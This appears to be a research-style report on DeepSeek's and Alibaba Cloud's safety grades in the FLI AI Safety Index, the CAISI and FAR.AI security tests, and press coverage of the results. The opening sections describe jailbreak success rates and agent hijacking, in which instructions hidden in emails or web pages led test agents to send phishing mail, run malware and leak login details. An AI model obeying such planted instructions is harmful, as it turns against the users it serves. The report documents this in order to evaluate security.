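The US government published a larger set of tests on 30 September 2025. They came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some of these were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

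CAISI found R1-0528 to be the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but under a common jailbreaking technique it still responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models. This agrees with Cisco's main finding. CAISI also avoided one weakness of Cisco's study by comparing DeepSeek with American models that were current at the time.

The evaluation also covered agent hijacking, which neither Cisco nor the three benchmarks had measured. CAISI defines hijacking as an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads during tasks such as checking email or browsing websites. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on leading US models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and handed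 over users' login details.

Hijacking is arguably the more serious weakness for people who run DeepSeek's models themselves. The user wants the harmful answer in a jailbreak but is the victim in a hijacking, and being able to modify the model doesn't help someone who never notices the attack.

The results also suggest that DeepSeek did not follow FLI's advice to fix the jailbreak problem before its next release. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, a month after the index appeared, but CAISI rated it less secure than R1-0528, which was released in May.

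Critics had good reason to object to how the government presented the findings. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The government had also commissioned it for a political purpose. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted that it followed President Trump's July AI Action Plan, which directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. The announcement mixed security results with claims about cost, market share and Chinese Communist Party narratives, none of which affects whether a model resists attack.

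In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes AI models such as Dolphin, argued that NIST had turned open science into a security scare. Hartford pointed out that the evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft by DeepSeek's models. This is a fair response to anyone who reads the report as proof of sabotage, but it doesn't address the jailbreak and hijacking results, which would be just as worrying if DeepSeek had neglected security.

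TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI ran the model weights locally rather than using the developers' online services. The DeepSeek results therefore describe the model without any filters the company may apply to its own service. They apply to a business that downloads the weights, but they may overstate the danger to someone using DeepSeek's app.

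### Tests of DeepSeek's later models

CAISI (2026) released another DeepSeek evaluation in May, but it covered only the capability and cost of V4 Pro, not its safety. It put the model about eight months behind the leading US models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4 and another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on each model in simulated email, calendars and documents, and none worked on GLM-5.2. It judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese open models against hijacking and jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 also answered fewer sensitive biological questions than those models, though far more than the US models.

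Zhipu (now Z.ai), a Chinese company that also releases its weights, had therefore done better than DeepSeek on these tests. This counts against Lutnick's reading of the 2025 results as a judgment on foreign AI in general, and suggests that neither Chinese origin nor open weights fully explains DeepSeek's weakness to prompt-based attacks.

This assessment's comparison with US models was uneven. CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters their developers provide to the public, and the Chinese models without any. It warned that tests of the companies' online services might give different results, especially for security.

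*Security Stress Test*, a study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, provided some evidence on that point. FAR.AI tested the model with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. Using attacks that required little skill, its testers got past the safeguards in 98 to 100 per cent of attempts in every area. One weakness, already publicly known in the previous model, remained in V4 Pro. FAR.AI said that anyone using the model through an API, the interface developers use to connect to an online service, could exploit it. People could therefore jailbreak DeepSeek's model without downloading and modifying its weights.

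## December 2025: Alibaba Cloud enters in last place

Alibaba Cloud entered the AI Safety Index in December 2025 with a D-minus and 0.98 grade points, the lowest score of the eight companies. DeepSeek finished one place higher with a D and 1.02. Alibaba had published neither a safety framework nor any tests of its flagship model for dangerous capabilities, and it did not answer the company survey. The gap between the two companies was so small that a different grade from a single reviewer could have put DeepSeek last.

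### Why FLI added Alibaba

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) started from the top ten models on the LMArena leaderboard on 8 October 2025. Their developers were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. FLI also kept Meta for one more edition. Meta no longer had a frontier model but was still investing heavily in superintelligence research.

LMArena ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers, so Alibaba qualified for the index because users liked Qwen's answers. Safety was not a factor. A developer with a weaker model and an equally thin safety record would have been left out, so eighth place means last among the makers of leading models, not last in the industry.

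FLI listed Qwen3-Max as Alibaba's flagship model and gathered evidence until 8 November 2025. One benchmark result in Alibaba's column came from a different Qwen model, and some of the governance evidence concerned the whole Alibaba group.

### The scores

The table shows the five lowest-scoring companies, whose overall scores fell between 0.98 and 1.17. Each total is the sum of the six domain scores that FLI published.

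| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Total | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 1.18 | 0.57 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 2.20 | 7.05 | 1.17 (D) |
| Z.ai | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 1.92 | 6.71 | 1.12 (D) |
| Meta | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.62 | 0.33 | 1.28 | 0.85 | 6.59 | 1.10 (D) |
| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.55 | 0 | 1.14 | 1.74 | 6.10 | 1.02 (D) |
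| Alibaba Cloud | 1.00 | 1.43 | 0.55 | 0 | 1.34 | 1.54 | 5.86 | 0.98 (D-) |

Alibaba ranked last overall but did not have the sole lowest score in any domain. It tied with DeepSeek for the lowest score in risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety. In the other three domains, xAI scored lowest in current harms, Z.ai in governance and Meta in information sharing. Alibaba ranked fourth of eight companies in governance, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and fifth in current harms.

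### No published tests and no framework

FLI entered "Not Mentioned" for Alibaba under all six risk assessment indicators. It found no dangerous-capability evaluations of Qwen3-Max for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research or scheming. It also found no outside testing before release and no bug bounty. Two of the six indicators were blank for all eight companies, since none had run a human uplift trial on its current model or commissioned an independent review of its safety evaluations.

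On the December grading scale, an F meant no credible assessment, while a D meant fragmented assessments with weak methods. Alibaba averaged exactly 1.00, a D, even though its blank column seems to fit the description of an F. DeepSeek had the same blanks and the same score, so the reviewers' leniency wasn't specific to Alibaba.

Chinese regulation is a possible but weak reason. FLI told the reviewers that no binding national rule in China explicitly addressed frontier AI risks. Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk AI applications, but Alibaba registers its Qwen models in Zhejiang province, where that rule does not apply. If every reviewer had given Alibaba an F for risk assessment, its overall score would have been 0.81, still a D-minus.

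Alibaba had no published safety framework either, and FLI noted this under each part of that domain. Its domain score of 0.55 is an F, but at least one reviewer must have given a higher grade, since the score is above zero. On the usual grade values, an average of 0.55 requires at least six reviewers, who could have given three Fs, two Ds and a D-plus, for example. Some reviewers may have given credit for a voluntary Chinese standard on AI risk management that FLI summarised in the grading sheet, although FLI listed no evidence that Alibaba followed it.

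### Benchmark results

Alibaba's results on four sets of safety benchmarks were uneven. The table compares them with DeepSeek's and with the best result among the eight companies, as FLI reported them.

| Benchmark | Better score | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Higher | no result | 0.87 | 0.98 (OpenAI) |
| AIR-Bench | Higher | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 (OpenAI) |
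| TrustLLM | Higher | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.64 (Anthropic) |
| Center for AI Safety tests | Lower | 71.3 | 62.9 | 38.8 (Anthropic) |

Alibaba's best result was on AIR-Bench, where its score was the third highest of the eight companies, ahead of Google DeepMind's 0.74 and Meta's 0.71. However, Stanford had tested Qwen3-235B, a smaller model with open weights, so the score is only indirect evidence about Qwen3-Max. Stanford had not run HELM Safety on Qwen3-Max.

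The last row averages six tests that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, helped FLI run on current models. Qwen3-Max had the worst average of the eight. About five-sixths of the gap between it and DeepSeek's R1 came from two tests, one of deception in text-based games and one of overconfidence on difficult academic questions. These are real weaknesses, but they don't show that Qwen3-Max was easier to misuse than R1. Qwen3-Max did slightly better than R1 on attacks against AI agents, scoring 87.2 to R1's 90.1 (lower is better). Both models got the worst possible score, 100, on refusing hazardous virology questions, as did the models from Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai.

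On TrustLLM, Qwen3-Max had the lowest truthfulness score of the eight models, 0.47, but tied with R1 for the highest safety score, 0.69. The two models had the same overall average, so this benchmark gave reviewers no reason to rank one company above the other.

### Weights, watermarks and privacy

Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max's weights private. It had released the weights of other Qwen3 models without tamper-resistant safeguards, much as OpenAI, Google and xAI had done with models below their flagships. DeepSeek had released its leading model in full, which seemed to lower its score in July, but in December it still scored 0.24 higher than Alibaba for current harms.

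Watermarking can't explain the difference, because FLI gave all three Chinese companies the same entry, based on China's binding labelling rules. The entry describes what the law requires and reports no check of whether Qwen's output carried the labels.

Privacy is a more likely reason. All eight companies trained on users' conversations by default, but FLI recorded only for Alibaba that users could not opt out of training on their de-identified content. People who wanted more privacy could run R1 on their own machines, but not Qwen3-Max. FLI published no comment explaining Alibaba's grade, which may reflect privacy, the Center for AI Safety tests or the missing HELM result.

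### A code of ethics and a case from 2021

Alibaba's 1.34 for governance was the highest score among the bottom five. FLI found no public whistleblowing policy but did find a code of ethics. Under the code, employees are to report violations of the law, the code or company policy to a compliance officer, and the company promises not to retaliate against them.

The document is weak evidence on AI safety. FLI linked to a version that Alibaba filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2014, the year it listed its shares in New York and long before it developed Qwen. In FLI's rating of whistleblowing policies, Alibaba scored above zero on only 6 of 29 items and averaged 0.5 out of 10. Its highest score was a 7, for the range of misconduct that employees can report. It scored zero for anonymous reporting, outside reporting channels and all four items specific to AI. DeepSeek and Z.ai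 averaged zero, while Google had the highest average, 4.9.

FLI also recorded a case that conflicts with the code's promise. In August 2021, an Alibaba employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexually assaulting her. According to FLI, the company had ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba fired the manager, but that November it also fired her, saying she had spread false information and damaged its reputation. FLI reported that Alibaba dismissed ten other employees who had publicised the case internally.

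The case had nothing to do with AI and was four years old by the time of the index. FLI advised reviewers to give evidence from the previous two years twice the weight of older cases. Still, the case was the only direct evidence they had of how Alibaba treats an employee who complains, and it makes a written promise of no retaliation less reassuring.

Alibaba outscored DeepSeek by 0.20 in this domain, although FLI had found an apparent case of retaliation at Alibaba and none at DeepSeek. The most likely reason is that the reviewers gave some credit for Alibaba's code of ethics. In July, DeepSeek seemed to benefit from having almost no public record on governance, but Alibaba's score suggests that in December a company could do slightly better with an old and general document, even with such a case on its record.

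### Little information for the public

On seven of the ten information sharing indicators, FLI found nothing to credit to Alibaba. The company:

- had not published the system prompt for Qwen3-Max;
- had no detailed specification of how the model should behave;
- had not submitted a report to the G7's Hiroshima process, though it is not based in a G7 country;
- had taken no public position on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI;
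- had not signed the Seoul commitments on frontier AI safety;
- had not answered FLI's survey;
- had no leader or employee among the signatories of FLI's superintelligence statement.

DeepSeek had the same gaps on all seven, so its 0.20 lead in this domain must come from the other three indicators, which covered incident reporting, openness about extreme risks and engagement with regulation. The two companies faced the same incident-reporting law, and the reviewers commended both for contributing to national safety standards, so openness about extreme risks is the most plausible difference. FLI noted that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks but recorded no similar progress at Alibaba.

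Alibaba said little about AI risks but still scored well above Meta, which got 0.85 in this domain. FLI attributed Meta's score to its leaders' public dismissal of existential risks and its lobbying against AI legislation.

### Whether FLI counted Qwen's safety work

Alibaba had published some safety work. In September 2025, its Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a family of open models that flag unsafe prompts and answers. Developers can use them as a filter around a chatbot. A technical report followed in October, before FLI stopped collecting evidence.

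FLI credited Alibaba with two publications on technical AI safety, one from 2024 and one from 2025, but its table gives only the numbers. Qwen3Guard might be the 2025 entry. It could meet FLI's definition, which covers work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale misuse and includes tools and model weights as well as papers. A general technical report on a Qwen model would probably not qualify, since FLI excluded model cards and research on capabilities.

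FLI's entries for Alibaba under risk assessment and current harms do not mention Qwen3Guard. Leaving it out of risk assessment was reasonable, because a filter is meant to block harmful requests whatever the model's abilities, and releasing one doesn't show that anyone at Alibaba tested Qwen3-Max for help with biological weapons. The case for considering it under current harms is stronger, because that domain covers safeguards in use. But FLI would have needed evidence that Alibaba ran the filter on its own service, and the benchmarks it relied on measure how models behave in tests, whether or not the company sells a filter.

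One more publication would probably not have changed Alibaba's existential safety grade. Alibaba scored zero with two publications, while Z.ai scored 0.33 with none and Meta scored 0.33 with six. Unlike Alibaba, Z.ai had told FLI that it was developing a strategy for existential risk, and it had described emergency controls, including the ability to roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. The reviewers seem to have cared more about plans and controls than about the number of papers, and FLI found no such plans or controls at Alibaba.

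### Recommendations to Alibaba

The Future of Life Institute recommended that Alibaba:

- publish a basic safety framework and risk assessment process, including system cards and basic evaluations of its models;
- improve substantially on benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety;
- establish and publish a whistleblowing policy;
- share more information, including by answering the next survey and joining international voluntary standards efforts;
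- consider signing the EU's code of practice.

FLI gave DeepSeek almost the same recommendations, plus a bug bounty, so they do little to explain why Alibaba finished lower. The advice on benchmarks only partly fits the evidence. Truthfulness was Qwen3-Max's clearest weakness on TrustLLM, but it scored 0.44 on fairness, higher than the models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. Alibaba had more to gain from better results on the Center for AI Safety tests.

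FLI named only one sign of progress at Alibaba, its contribution to the binding national standard on watermarking. That standard makes AI-generated material easier to recognise, but it doesn't address the gaps in testing and planning that account for Alibaba's lowest grades.

### How much last place means

Alibaba finished 0.04 behind DeepSeek and 0.19 behind xAI, which was fourth. Google DeepMind, in third, was 0.91 ahead of xAI, almost five times the spread of the whole bottom group. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), a two-page summary, describes this as a clear divide and puts the largest gaps in risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The published scores support that description, and a company's side of the divide is much better evidence about its safety practices than its exact rank within the bottom group.

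DeepSeek's overall score was 0.04 higher than Alibaba's because of its 0.24 lead in current harms, averaged over six domains. The companies tied in three domains, and Alibaba's 0.20 lead in governance offset DeepSeek's 0.20 lead in information sharing.

One reviewer could have reversed the order of Alibaba and DeepSeek. All the current harms scores are possible averages of three letter grades, and FLI required at least three reviewers. If three people graded the domain, raising one of Alibaba's grades by a full letter would have added 0.33 to its domain score and about 0.06 to its overall score. Alibaba would then have finished with 1.03 and a D, and DeepSeek would have been last.

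Alibaba received a D-minus because FLI rounds down. Rounded to the nearest grade, its 0.98 would be a D, the same letter as the four companies above it. Its total was 0.14 points short of the 6.00 it needed for a D under FLI's method. A rise in its safety frameworks score from 0.55 to 0.69, which is still an F, would have been enough.

Alibaba's last place depended less on the choice of domains. It would still have come last if FLI had left out any one of risk assessment, existential safety, governance or information sharing. Without current harms, it would have tied with DeepSeek. It would have risen to seventh, with Meta in last place, only if FLI had left out safety frameworks.

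### What a framework would have changed

Alibaba could have passed three of the companies above it by publishing a safety framework. Meta's framework, which FLI's reviewers graded at 1.62, gives an idea of the standard Alibaba would have had to meet. Meta described catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons, and set three levels of risk, at which it would release a model, withhold it or stop development. FLI considered the trigger for safeguards too high and found it unclear who made the decisions.

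Suppose Alibaba had published a framework that earned the same 1.62, with every other grade unchanged:

1. Its safety frameworks score would have risen by 1.07, from 0.55 to 1.62.
2. Its total would have risen from 5.86 to 6.93.
3. Its overall score, a sixth of that total, would have been about 1.16.

That would have put Alibaba fifth, behind xAI and ahead of Z.ai and Meta. If only DeepSeek had published a framework and received the same score for it, DeepSeek would have risen to about 1.20 and fourth place. If both companies had published one, DeepSeek would have been fourth, xAI fifth and Alibaba sixth.

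The calculation holds all other grades fixed, which is unlikely in practice. A framework that included real tests of Qwen3-Max could also have raised Alibaba's grade for risk assessment, and one that addressed loss of control could have raised its grade for existential safety. But the reviewers might have given a first attempt less than 1.62. A framework score of 0.88, which Z.ai received without publishing a framework, would still have lifted Alibaba to 1.03, past DeepSeek.

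Z.ai got that score partly by answering FLI's survey. FLI emailed the questions on 13 October and asked for answers by 31 October. The five companies that replied took the first five places, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba took the last three. In its answers, Z.ai described outside testing before release, a policy of notifying regulators about unacceptable risks, and a safety staff of 20 to 30 people. This gave the reviewers evidence in several domains, so replying could help a company's score far beyond the one information-sharing indicator for survey participation.

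If Alibaba had matched Z.ai's scores in risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety, its overall score would have been about 1.17, nearly level with xAI's. That gain is slightly larger than the one it would have made with a framework like Meta's. But the survey could have raised its score that much only if Alibaba had comparable practices to report, and FLI found no public evidence that it did.

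## How Western and Chinese media reported the grades

Most news reports on the 2025 editions treated the low grades as a failure of the whole AI industry and said little about DeepSeek or Alibaba. In December, Reuters and Axios omitted both companies' overall grades, the Los Angeles Times and Fortune reported the results correctly, and the investor site Stocktwits mistook the July grades for the new ones. Reuters, the Guardian and the Independent asked the Chinese companies for comment but published no reply. It is still unclear how widely Chinese-language media covered the index.

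### FLI's press releases

FLI issued a press release with each edition, and neither focused on the Chinese companies. Hardin (2025), in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, led the July release with two Western rivals and warned that every company was still falling short. Hardin listed DeepSeek's R1 among the new models with "astonishing capability leaps" and first mentioned the company's grade in the sixth paragraph, which reported that DeepSeek and Zhipu had both failed. Hardin gave no scores and didn't mention that DeepSeek was last.

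Hardin immediately qualified the two failing grades with FLI's caution that the index rewards practices less common in Chinese corporate culture. Hardin added that Chinese companies rely less on governing themselves because China already regulates advanced AI, whereas the US and the UK had passed no such rules for frontier AI. *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) includes both points in its key findings.

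The remark about culture is a fair warning about what the index measures. Hardin's remark about regulation needs more care, because China's binding national rules did not explicitly address the frontier risks that the index covered. A journalist who repeated it without this detail could have implied that the Chinese government was already checking DeepSeek's models for dangers the company had published no tests on.

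The remark also suited FLI's campaign for binding rules. In the same release, FLI president Max Tegmark called legally binding safety standards the only solution, and China was an example of a country that had at least started to regulate.

Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced the December edition but gave no letter grades. Cumming placed Alibaba and DeepSeek among five "stragglers", with xAI, Z.ai and Meta, but did not say which came last or that Alibaba was new to the index. Cumming singled out only one Chinese company, Z.ai, whose chief executive had signed FLI's statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

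Cumming also left out the remarks on Chinese regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025) still covers the subject in an item headed "Chinese Regulatory Context" just below the scorecard, but a reporter working only from the press release would not have seen it.

### Whether the gap had widened

According to Cumming's headline, the top performers had widened their lead over the rest. Whether that is true depends on how one measures the lead. The table compares three measures, all calculated from FLI's published overall scores.

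| Gap in grade points | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Between third and fourth place | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Between the average of the top three and the average of the others | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| Between first and last place | 2.27 | 1.69 |

Only the first measure supports the headline. The other two gaps shrank, mainly because DeepSeek and Z.ai scored higher. Without Alibaba, which was not in the July edition, the second gap in December is slightly smaller still, at 1.25. FLI changed some of its indicators between the editions, so none of these comparisons is exact, and the same caution applies to Cumming's claim.

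The overall score of DeepSeek, one of the "stragglers", had risen by 0.65 since July, more than any other company's, and its grade had gone from an F to a D. Neither Cumming nor Reuters, Axios, Fortune or the Independent mentioned this, though Axios repeated that the gap was widening.

In another misleading claim, Cumming wrote in the release that five leading companies had participated in FLI's survey "for the first time". OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu had already answered it in July, so only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new. Cumming may have meant that five companies had never before answered in the same round. The release also lists all eight companies as "participating", although three had not answered the survey.

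### July: the missing Fs

The Guardian's *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025) focused on the industry's lack of plans for controlling very advanced AI. Tegmark compared the companies to someone about to open a giant nuclear power plant in New York City with no plan to prevent a meltdown. The newspaper gave the overall grades of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and named DeepSeek and Zhipu among the seven companies in the index, but did not report that both had failed.

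The Guardian also left out FLI's remarks on Chinese regulation and corporate culture, which were meant to qualify the grades and would have made little sense without them. It counted five reviewers on the panel, but FLI lists six.

*AI giants 'fundamentally unprepared' for dangers of human level intelligence*, an article in the London business newspaper City AM, listed the two Chinese companies among seven developers, none of which scored higher than a D for existential safety. That was true, but it grouped DeepSeek's zero with Anthropic's 1.00, the best score in the domain.

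The Croatian technology site Bug reported in *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki* ("AI safety grades of leading companies") that DeepSeek and Zhipu received poor overall grades, but that stricter Chinese regulation might explain their weaker results on measures of self-governance and transparency. Bug described those measures as aligned with the West, which is stronger than FLI's own wording. It also attributed OpenAI's lead in current harms partly to the company's published whistleblowing policy, although FLI counts whistleblowing under governance.

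### December: headlines and results

The Future of Life Institute lists Semafor, Reuters, Axios, Quartz, NBC News, Mashable, Euronews and the Los Angeles Times among the outlets that covered the December edition. Several named no company in their headlines. The Reuters story, *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (Kachwala, 2025), names Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta in its first sentence and gives no grades. DeepSeek and Alibaba appear only in the last sentence, among the companies that had not responded to requests for comment.

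Malaysia's The Star republished this version, as did BNN Bloomberg on 3 December and The Philadelphia Inquirer on 4 December, both under the headline *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). Readers in several countries therefore learned of the index from a story that left out which company had come last.

Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025) also blamed the industry in its headline and gave no overall grades for the Chinese companies. NBC News reported more detail. A version of its story on the site NBC News Clone, *Leading AI companies' safety practices are falling short, new report says*, has Alibaba last with a D-minus and DeepSeek second to last. The site describes its articles as rewritten, so some of the wording may not be NBC's, but The American Bazaar, a US news site that combined the Reuters and NBC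 reports, printed several of the same passages, including the one that gives Alibaba's grade.

On 5 December, Fortune republished Kulp's *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (2025) from the newsletter Tech Brew, with a headline naming Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. Lee's *Mostly low grades for tech firms on AI safety efforts* (2025), in the Los Angeles Times print edition of 7 December, took a local angle and led with the C-plus grades of two San Francisco companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Independent published *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* (2025) on 9 December. The Indian site Asianet Newsable carried *Anthropic, OpenAI Lead New AI Safety Index* (2025) from the news service of Stocktwits, a social network for investors.

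The table shows what these seven reports said about the two companies. DeepSeek actually placed seventh with a D, and Alibaba placed eighth with a D-minus.

| Report | Companies named in the headline | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kachwala, Reuters | None | No result | No result |
| Axios | None | No overall result | No overall result |
| NBC News Clone | None | Second to last | Last, D- |
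| Kulp, Fortune | Meta, DeepSeek, xAI | Seventh, "Ds or a D-" | Last, "Ds or a D-" |
| Lee, Los Angeles Times | None | D | D- |
| The Independent | None | Just ahead of Alibaba | Lowest |
| Stocktwits | Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu | F (wrong) | Missing |

None of the seven headlines named Alibaba, which ranked last. Editors may have thought Western readers would recognise DeepSeek, Meta and xAI more easily than Alibaba's cloud division. The 0.04 difference between Alibaba and DeepSeek was also too small to merit much attention, so omitting Alibaba is a lesser fault than giving a wrong grade.

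### Old grades reported as new

Stocktwits made the most serious mistake. It reported that FLI had released the index on Wednesday, 3 December, and then gave the grades from July. Four of its seven grades were out of date:

| Company | Grade in the Stocktwits story | December grade |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |

Anthropic, xAI and Meta received the same grades in both editions. The story also quotes a comment by Stuart Russell that FLI had published in July. The writer most likely opened FLI's page for the older edition, which has a similar layout and contains both the grades and the quotation.

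This mix-up was especially unfavorable to the Chinese companies. DeepSeek and Zhipu were the only companies with failing grades in July, and Stocktwits put both Fs in its headline. It did not mention Alibaba because Alibaba was not in the July edition. A reader would have concluded that both Chinese companies in the story had failed and that no American company had, but in December no company failed overall.

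### Errors about particular domains

Axios reported that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had all failed on safety frameworks because none had published one. DeepSeek and Alibaba did get an F, but Z.ai got a D-minus, partly because of its survey answers. Axios's inference was understandable, since it would have been correct in July.

Axios also overstated one of OpenAI's grades, reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI had received As and Bs for information sharing, risk assessment and governance, when OpenAI got a C-plus for governance. It listed xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba as the companies behind the top three but left out Z.ai, the highest-ranked Chinese company.

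In the same story, Axios cited its co-founders Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, who argued that even if American companies became safer, everyone would still be dependent on China and other foreign actors. The point is reasonable, since a dangerous model could come from any country, but the December scores do not show a clear national divide among the weaker companies. Z.ai finished ahead of Meta, and xAI was only 0.19 ahead of Alibaba.

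The Independent reported that Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades. This is true of Alibaba and DeepSeek, but Z.ai, which is also Chinese, came fifth with a D, just above Meta, which received the same grade.

The Independent's headline was a bigger problem because it put "most harmful" in quotation marks, although nobody quoted in the story used those words and the story never identified the AI in question. The index does not measure which AI has done the most harm. Its closest domain is current harms, where xAI received the only F, DeepSeek ranked fourth of eight and Alibaba ranked fifth. A reader who connected the headline with the sentence about Chinese companies would have wrongly concluded that those companies were the most harmful.

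Fortune's headline has a similar weakness, although Kulp gave the order of the companies correctly. According to the headline, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI earned some of the worst possible grades on an "existential safety index". All three failed the existential safety domain, but so did Z.ai and Alibaba, and xAI had the highest score of the five. The wording also makes one domain sound like the subject of the whole index.

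### What NBC added about DeepSeek

NBC's story came closest to explaining DeepSeek's grade. In the version on NBC News Clone, the reporter names two of the gaps that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had found, the lack of a safety framework and of a whistleblowing policy, and contrasts DeepSeek with "all leading American companies". The contrast is right for frameworks but too strong for whistleblowing, because Anthropic had only promised to publish its policy soon, according to FLI.

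The story also mentions that DeepSeek had released a new model two days before the index came out, which seemed to match Google's Gemini 3 in several areas. It then describes the company's poor safety record. FLI had stopped gathering evidence weeks earlier, so the grade could not reflect anything DeepSeek had done to make the new model safer.

The NBC reporter disclosed a possible conflict of interest. The reporter had a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which had received money from FLI. According to the disclosure, the centre had no influence on NBC's reporting. Most of the outside comment in the story comes from Tegmark and Sabina Nong, who investigates AI safety at FLI. Kulp's story quotes only Tegmark, who is also from FLI. Neither story includes a critic of the index or a specialist on Chinese AI policy who could have questioned how FLI graded companies under a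 different legal system.

### Why the regulation remark mattered

The December stories from Reuters, Axios, Fortune and the Independent do not mention Chinese regulation, and neither does the copy of NBC's report. FLI had given journalists less reason to discuss it this time. In its press release, Tegmark complained that American AI companies were less regulated than restaurants, and Reuters quoted him.

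Tegmark went further in his interview with NBC, saying that the only reason for so many Cs, Ds and Fs was that there were "fewer regulations on AI than on making sandwiches". This is a plausible explanation for the American companies' grades, but not for those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, which came last even though they must put their public chatbots through a government security assessment. In Kulp's story, Tegmark used the same comparison but limited it to industries in the US, which avoids this problem.

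The Chinese companies' results suggest a narrower conclusion than Tegmark's. Regulation would raise a company's grade if it required the kind of evidence FLI's reviewers credit, such as published tests for dangerous capabilities or a safety framework. Kulp mentions one such law in California, which requires frontier AI companies to disclose safety information about catastrophic risks. A company can pass China's security assessment without publishing such information.

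Journalists who left out the Chinese rules therefore omitted both an excuse for DeepSeek and Alibaba and a reason to doubt that just any regulation would raise their low grades.

### Chinese-language coverage

Fxbaogao, a Chinese database of research reports, hosts the English text of the Future of Life Institute's July report under the Chinese title *AI安全指数* ("AI Safety Index") and the institute's Chinese name, 未来生命研究所. The text includes the F grades for DeepSeek and Zhipu and the institute's remarks about China. Fxbaogao added no commentary, so the page doesn't show what any journalist or expert in China thought of the grades.

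A brief search found no Chinese-language news story about either edition, and none in the South China Morning Post, the Hong Kong newspaper that had reported on the US government's tests of DeepSeek that autumn. This is weak evidence, because the search was small and many Chinese technology writers publish on WeChat, which general search engines cover poorly, so it could easily have missed a story. It is unknown whether Chinese outlets reported the low marks, disputed them or left them out.

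FLI's list of outlets that covered the December edition includes no Chinese ones, but this does not prove that Chinese media ignored it. The list ends with "and more", and an American organisation has good reason to advertise the outlets its own audience knows.

Some English-language outlets elsewhere in Asia did not report the correct grades. The Star in Malaysia ran the Reuters story, which had none, while Asianet Newsable in India repeated the old grades from Stocktwits. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story on the next edition's July 2026 results, mistakenly swaps the places of DeepSeek and Z.ai in one sentence.

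### No public answer from DeepSeek or Alibaba

At least three newsrooms asked DeepSeek or Alibaba for comment. The Guardian approached DeepSeek in July 2025, and Reuters and the Independent contacted both DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in December. Reuters said neither had responded, and the Guardian and the Independent published no reply. Axios and Kulp do not mention asking any company for comment. The copy of NBC's story contains statements only from OpenAI and Google.

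Google DeepMind told The Guardian in July that the ratings did not take account of all its safety work, and told Reuters in December that it would keep improving safety as its models advanced. OpenAI told Reuters that it tested its models rigorously. xAI replied to Reuters with "Legacy media lies", which Reuters took to be an automated message.

The American companies Anthropic and Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai also did not respond to Reuters, according to Kachwala, although Anthropic had the highest score in the index and Z.ai had answered FLI's survey. DeepSeek may have been less free to reply than its American competitors because of reported government limits on its contact with the media. FLI's evidence includes no similar report about Alibaba.

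DeepSeek and Alibaba did not reply, so it is unclear whether they accepted, rejected or ignored the grades. Mistral, the French company that came last in July 2026, responded to AFP's question by objecting that the index did not suit its way of developing models. DeepSeek could have raised a similar objection about its open weights, but no such statement is known.

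## July 2026: DeepSeek fails again, Alibaba does not

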